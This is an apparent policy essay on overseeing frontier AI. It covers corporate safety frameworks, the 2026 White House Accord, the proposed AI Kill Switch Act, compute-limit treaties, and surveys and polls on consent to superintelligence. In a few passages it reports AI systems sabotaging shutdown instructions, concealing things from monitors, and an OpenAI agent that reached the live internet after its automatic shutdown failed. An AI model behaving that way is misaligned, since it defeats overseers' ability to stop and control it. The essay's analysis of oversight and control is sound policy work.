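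Even examiners with legal powers can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and had not made it promptly fix the problems they found.

### Deciding what to do about it

In the United States, most of the rules for responding to a dangerous finding come from the companies' own safety frameworks. In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each company on each criterion, so a company can dispute any grade.

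Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, including who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
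| Overall | 18% | 54% |

These scores measure written promises, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework, and some have revised theirs since. But decisions made under pressure depend heavily on what people have agreed beforehand, and the frameworks were weak on this. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. An evaluator who found a serious fault at such a company could not tell from its framework what had to happen next. The governance scores suggest this is also the easiest part to fix, since other companies and industries already provide good examples to follow.

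Companies can also change their own rules. In 2023 Anthropic promised that by the time its models reached the third level of safeguards, it would define the fourth, including the tests that would warn when it was needed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model at the third level without defining those tests. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the promise. The main list of changes on its website did not mention this, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

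California's SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is hard to violate. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, alongside its main safety policy.

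The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds people to check the controls. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
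2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from the other layers.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed the internal team, hired the outside auditor and announced a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" for the board committee to have met.

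The Accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A more basic weakness is that auditors assess whether controls operate "as intended", so a company that set weak controls could pass. None of the four layers specifies a finding that would stop a model, though the minimum standards due in January could do so. If all six companies meet the deadlines, outsiders will know that the teams and committees exist, but they won't know whether these bodies can restrain a company until one of them objects to something profitable.

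The US government has little basis for making the decision itself. Under a June 2026 executive order, companies may give it access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the arrangement is voluntary and that the companies help decide which models it covers.

### Making the decision stick

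No law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their own systems, according to a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require large developers to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these. An appeal to the Secretary would not suspend the order, and a company that disobeyed could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

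The incidents that allow an order include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, pursuit of a goal that nobody intended, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. This list is broad, but the bill has several gaps:

- The Secretary can give an order only once an incident has occurred, which is too late if the first incident is irreversible.
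- Incidents in structured testing do not count. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and reached real servers, so lawyers could argue either way.
- The bill covers only companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that kept its only powerful model in-house would be exempt.
- The government would check that a shutdown had worked after ordering one, but the bill does not require any drills.

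The best practical test so far began on 12 June 2026, when a government order barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off every user worldwide. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the shutdown within about a day. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

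This shows that a government can quickly have a commercial model switched off. But this was an easy case, because the models ran on servers Anthropic controlled, the company complied and the models did not resist. The episode also shows the risk of deciding hastily. The government acted on a report that researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities.

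Companies have had less success stopping agents they run internally. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told 31 members of Congress on 2 September that it was building fully automatic shutdown for severe misalignment. Eighteen days later, an automatic shutdown failed when one of OpenAI's agents reached the live internet, and staff had to end the run by hand.

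Regular surprise drills would produce better evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, a company needs about 30 successful drills in a row to show that its shutdown fails less than 10% of the time. With one drill a month, that takes two and a half years. Drills would not help with a model that people have already downloaded, since its developer cannot switch off their copies.

### Covering everyone who could build the system

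SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act would not stop a developer in another country, and no Chinese company signed the Accord. MIRI's draft agreement is the most detailed plan for covering developers in every country. It would ban large training runs worldwide and verify the ban through the specialised chips that such runs need.

Scher and colleagues propose that governments first find the existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity use and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 H100s provide. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips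 might later replace some visits.

The cap is low enough to make large violations slow. Sixteen H100s can perform at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At half that speed, which is realistic for training, they would need about four years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. But they would reach 10²² operations, where monitoring is supposed to start, in about two weeks, so small violations would be much easier to hide.

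Nobody has tried such a system on AI chips. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures. They consider even one superintelligence built outside MIRI's agreement as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so the agreement would have to work much better than the nuclear treaty has.

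Under the draft, a council of the United States and China would have to approve challenge inspections (visits to sites where someone suspects cheating) by consensus. On a plain reading, either country could block an inspection of itself. The other would still have its satellites and spies, and a refusal would be suspicious, but a suspicious refusal is weaker evidence than an inspector's report.

### How quickly a compute limit wears away

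Better training methods gradually weaken a compute limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent estimate, that they fall to about a sixth. If the operations needed fall by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run of 10²⁴ operations achieves what would take *g*ᵗ × 10²⁴ today.

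| Years from now | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ run, at threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |

At the sixfold yearly rate, a legal run two years from now would match one that uses 36 times the limit today. The cap on chips would weaken at the same rate, so sixteen unmonitored H100s could then do in about six weeks what takes them four years now. The sixfold rate may be too high for small runs, because some new methods help large runs more.

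Regulators could lower the limit as methods improve, and Aguirre would let an international agency do so. If methods improved sixfold a year, after two years regulators would have to cut MIRI's limit to about 2.8 × 10²² operations and the cap on unmonitored chips to less than half an H100. They would soon have to inspect ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and would not want anyway.

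They also propose restricting research. If the restrictions succeed, efficiency stops improving and the limit stays effective, so the table describes what happens if the restrictions fail. Scher and colleagues think they could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors could check that permitted training runs use only approved methods.

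This is a good reply to the simple objection that compute limits expire. But a new idea is much easier to hide than a data centre, and a single idea can have a large effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

AI systems that do research are a bigger problem for the reply. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 and had some part in over 90% of it. MIRI's draft would leave existing models in use, so a small secret team could use them to look for better methods, and an inspector might see only chips running an old model. Scher and colleagues concede that AI able to automate much of AI development would call for controls on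 how people use models, which would be more invasive. They wrote in 2025 that the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. That judgement looks weaker now, though the secret team would still need chips to test its ideas.

### Measuring capability instead of compute

A METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* says that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using computing power more efficiently, not from using more of it. This is a reason to base limits on what models can do. Chips still matter, because frontier development takes thousands of specialised ones, as Scher and colleagues point out.

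More efficient training would also weaken the Kill Switch Act, which covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. At the sixfold rate, if a system costs $100 million to train today, training an equally capable one in two years would cost less than $3 million, even if chips got no cheaper. The bill does require the government to update its definitions every year.

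OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight. Better algorithms improve the figure, as does more computing power. Thezvi welcomes the proposal but notes that companies divide text into fragments differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. The measure also leaves out later training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's graph, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of the nearly three years of progress between them.

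Another option is to combine many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on such an index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. If a point near the top of the scale represents a bigger or smaller improvement than one near the bottom, "twice as fast" has no definite meaning. A regulator can avoid this problem by limiting particular abilities, such as breaking into a hardened network, which a model either can or cannot do.

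A company must train a model before anyone can test whether it exceeds a capability limit, but the compute for a training run is known in advance. A sensible rule would therefore use a compute threshold to decide which runs need supervision, and tests during those runs to decide whether they may continue.

Measures of pace can also show whether oversight is keeping up. Infobae reports that Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its agents, and that 6% of the company's computing power for AI research went to safety work in one week of July. These figures come from Anthropic itself, and the low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitors missed bad decisions. The figures would be stronger evidence if embedded evaluators checked them.

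Amodei wants legislation to include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". One version he suggests is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop the next one. A 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The wait would not limit how much each generation improved. If each one doubled the speed of research, four generations would still make research 16 times as fast.

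A waiting period is easier to verify than a limit on compute or capability. An evaluator needs only the date the company finished the model and the date it first used the model for research, both of which should be in internal logs. The company could avoid the wait by calling each retrained version an update, unless the law defined a new model by how much its measured abilities had improved.

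## Scientific consensus and public consent as conditions

The 2025 Statement requires scientific consensus and strong public support before its prohibition can be lifted, so good evidence about a system and the rules around it would not be enough. A legislature that adopted those two conditions would need a way to tell when they had been met.

### How scientists establish agreement

The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. Its authors assess published studies rather than doing new research for the panel. They answer comments from outside reviewers and attach a level of confidence or probability to their main findings ("very likely" means a probability of at least 90%). Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, but the authors can refuse changes that contradict the full report.

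Even with this process, agreement took decades. In 1995 the panel found that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. In 2001 it said people had "likely" caused most of the recent warming, and it raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Climate scientists had long records of measurements and a physical theory that separate groups could test, whereas the Statement requires agreement about a kind of system that nobody has built.

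The IPCC has never declared a level of warming safe. Governments chose the temperature limits in the Paris Agreement, because how much risk to accept is a political question. Scientists could likewise agree on the probability that an AI system escapes control and still disagree about whether to build it.

The International AI Safety Report resembles the IPCC's work in some ways. More than 100 experts contribute to it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. But governments do not approve the text line by line. The report describes disagreements among experts and makes no policy recommendations. A legislature can use it to learn what researchers know about loss of control, but nobody has asked its contributors to certify that a superintelligence would be safe. The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created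 in August 2025, also informs governments without prescribing policy.

Any body that had to declare a consensus would need a precise claim to judge. "AI is controllable" is too vague. A better claim would be that if a particular company trains a particular model under stated safeguards, the chance of an irreversible loss of control is below one in 10,000. Experts could accept or reject that claim and give their reasons, but they may not yet have the tools to judge it well. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement.

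### Surveys of researchers

Most surveys have asked researchers how dangerous AI is, not whether anyone can develop superintelligence safely. The best-known survey dates from 2023. Its lead author writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the group contacted around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

AI Impacts gave different people different versions of its survey questions. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). On a separate question, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at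 all tasks, a result cited by Scher and colleagues. IFLScience reports that between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave extinction or disempowerment more than a 10% chance.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that worried activists produced the result, but it also means that many of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the question.

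A different question produced a very different impression. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part in a survey in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use, the most common answer. Overall, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks.

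The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about criminals, who are already using AI. Neither result shows that researchers agree superintelligence would be safe, and the first suggests they don't.

Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a standing panel of AI experts in May and June of that year. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if AI instead came to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The second scenario is much closer to the one in which the Statement's condition would matter.

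In the Delphi method, experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study that used this method with 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years under existing practices. Their definition of catastrophe included losses above $100 billion, so these figures aren't comparable to estimates of extinction risk. Seeing other people's reasons can help experts correct mistakes, but it can also lead them to converge to avoid standing out.

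The most direct recent evidence on slowing down is a small survey of 103 AI researchers, conducted in October 2026 by Cybernews, a technology publication. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points. About 64% of respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect to be good.

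### Who counts as an expert

The choice of experts can change a survey's result more than the wording of its questions. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50% before the discussion, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and probably few people who thought the danger was imaginary came.

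Even among specialists, views differ by employer. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies, and the group split over whether governments should set "red lines" that trigger a strong response. Employees of frontier companies have seen systems that academics have not, but they also have more to gain from continuing development, so a fair panel would include both groups and publish their answers separately.

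### What insiders' estimates measure

Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, but he considers the risk from present models low, so his warning is about where development is heading. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Coxon wrote that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private, according to International Business Times.

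Well-informed people disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). Different definitions alone cannot explain a ten-thousandfold gap, although the people giving these estimates do not all mean the same thing by catastrophe, and some assume that development continues as it is.

Experience cannot easily show who is right. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction at 10% per decade, another puts it at 0.1%, and an observer initially trusts them equally. After a decade without a catastrophe, the probability that the first expert is right falls only to

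0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%.

After five such decades it is still about 37%. Weather forecasters, by contrast, find out every day whether it rained, so anyone can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days they give a 10% chance of rain.

These estimates therefore record what people believe and can't prove that AI development is safe or dangerous. They are still useful for judging whether a scientific consensus exists, because consensus depends on what experts believe. Current estimates show that the Statement's scientific condition is unmet. Even if all the experts gave a very low estimate, people would still have to examine the evidence behind it.

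### What polls say about consent

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the Statement. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until someone proves it safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

The 64% combines two opinions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% did not want superhuman AI ever to be developed and 34% would accept it once people had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Only the 34% hold the Statement's position. If the 30% kept their view, proof of safety could not raise public support above about 70%. Hardin quotes Tegmark's summary that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".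 The 95% includes everyone who did not choose the fastest option, even the roughly 31% who gave some other answer.

Other pollsters have offered different choices, and the table includes four of their polls. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports one by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports one by Public First for Politico, and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports one by the progressive firm Data for Progress. The fourth comes from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

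| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Politico, September 2026, 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Data for Progress, September 2026, more than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
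| Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |

The AP-NORC figure of 64% matches the institute's by coincidence and does not confirm it, because someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to prohibit anything. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, although most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

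Public support for a ban depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that studies AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about banning a local data centre. The institute reports in *The AI Safety Majority* that 57% supported a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative had mandatory safeguards. A poll that offers only a ban or a race will therefore exaggerate support for a ban. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) finds that most voters prefer measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules.

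Poll results on danger are just as sensitive to wording. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 37% called the risk significant or almost certain. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A journalist could cite these figures to report either that most Americans fear extinction or that most do not.

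In polls with different sponsors and question wordings, Americans consistently want more caution. This is good evidence against the claim that they already support the race to superintelligence. Their support for a complete and lasting prohibition is less certain, and the polls provide little evidence about whether they would consent to superintelligence after scientists had declared it safe.

### Whose consent, and in what form

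A poll is a weak form of consent. Respondents answer in seconds, they do not set the terms, and nobody has to act on the result. A legislative vote is stronger because members can study the evidence and attach conditions, and they answer to voters afterwards. But members may vote for reasons unrelated to AI, and companies can lobby them. A vote in Congress would also give no say to people in other countries, who would face the same danger from an American superintelligence.

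A treaty would represent more countries, but not necessarily their people. Under MIRI's draft agreement, an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China would govern the halt. Scher and colleagues defend this by saying it reflects who has power over AI development. That is a practical reason, but it does not mean that everyone else has consented.

Public opinion also varies widely between countries. Asterisk (2026) cites Stanford University's finding that more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. Weighted by population, about three quarters of people across the two countries would hold this favourable view, although most Americans do not. The question concerned AI in general, so Chinese respondents might feel differently about superintelligence. Still, a global majority could approve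 something that most people in one country reject.

Under the most defensible arrangement, the legislature of each of the main countries would have to approve a specific project after independent experts had published their findings, so people would be consenting to something definite. This would give each country a veto, which raises the objection that nobody could ever satisfy the conditions.

### Is the ban permanent in disguise?

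A reader of thezvi's post on the Statement asks whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, ever met both conditions, and suspects they are an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. Few technologies met them in advance. People came to accept cars and electricity as they used them, and learned about many of the dangers from accidents.

Genetic engineering is a partial counterexample, because experts and the public in one city each lifted a restriction on it within a few years. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists agreed the following year, at a conference at Asilomar, California, that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium in 1976 while a board of residents studied the research. The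 board recommended letting it go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in 1977.

Biologists had an advantage, though, because they could begin with weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories and learn from small mistakes. They also agreed on safeguards for particular experiments without promising that genetic engineering as a whole would be safe. Scientists could similarly judge one limited increase in AI capability at a time, and legislators could lift the ban in stages. This would not help with the final step to a system that might escape control, for which the evidence would have to be indirect.

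A ban is effectively permanent if its supporters cannot describe any result that would change their minds. Legislators could guard against this by specifying the required evidence in advance and setting regular reviews. They would also have to set the share of experts who must agree well below 100%, since otherwise a single committed opponent could block approval. Such a ban might still last a long time (Scher and colleagues expect that theirs could last decades), but there would be a known way to end it.

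Ball objected to the words "until proven safe" and said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement and assumed its organisers had added the conditions as a compromise.

### Consensus can be wrong, or bought

Experts can agree on a calculation and still be wrong about the danger. In 1954 American scientists expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, to release energy equal to about six million tonnes of TNT. It released about 15 million, because the scientists, though highly competent, had all wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

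Reviewers, like safeguards, can fail together. Suppose 11 reviewers each have an 80% chance of judging a safety claim correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 1.2% of the time. If they all rely on the same company's test and are right or wrong together, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, however many reviewers there are.

Money can create the same dependence. O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI research was rapidly moving into private companies when they conducted their survey. If most experts worked for companies that wanted to build superintelligence, or depended on them for access to models, their consensus would be less reassuring. Campaigners can influence the process too. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey partly because the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk.

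These are reasons to design the scientific condition carefully rather than drop it, because without it a smaller group with the same weaknesses would make the decision. Governments could fund several review teams in different countries, give each its own access to the model, and have them reach their conclusions before they confer. People with a financial stake could give evidence but not vote. The teams could publish dissenting opinions so legislators could see whether the minority had found a fault in the evidence or merely wanted a stricter limit.
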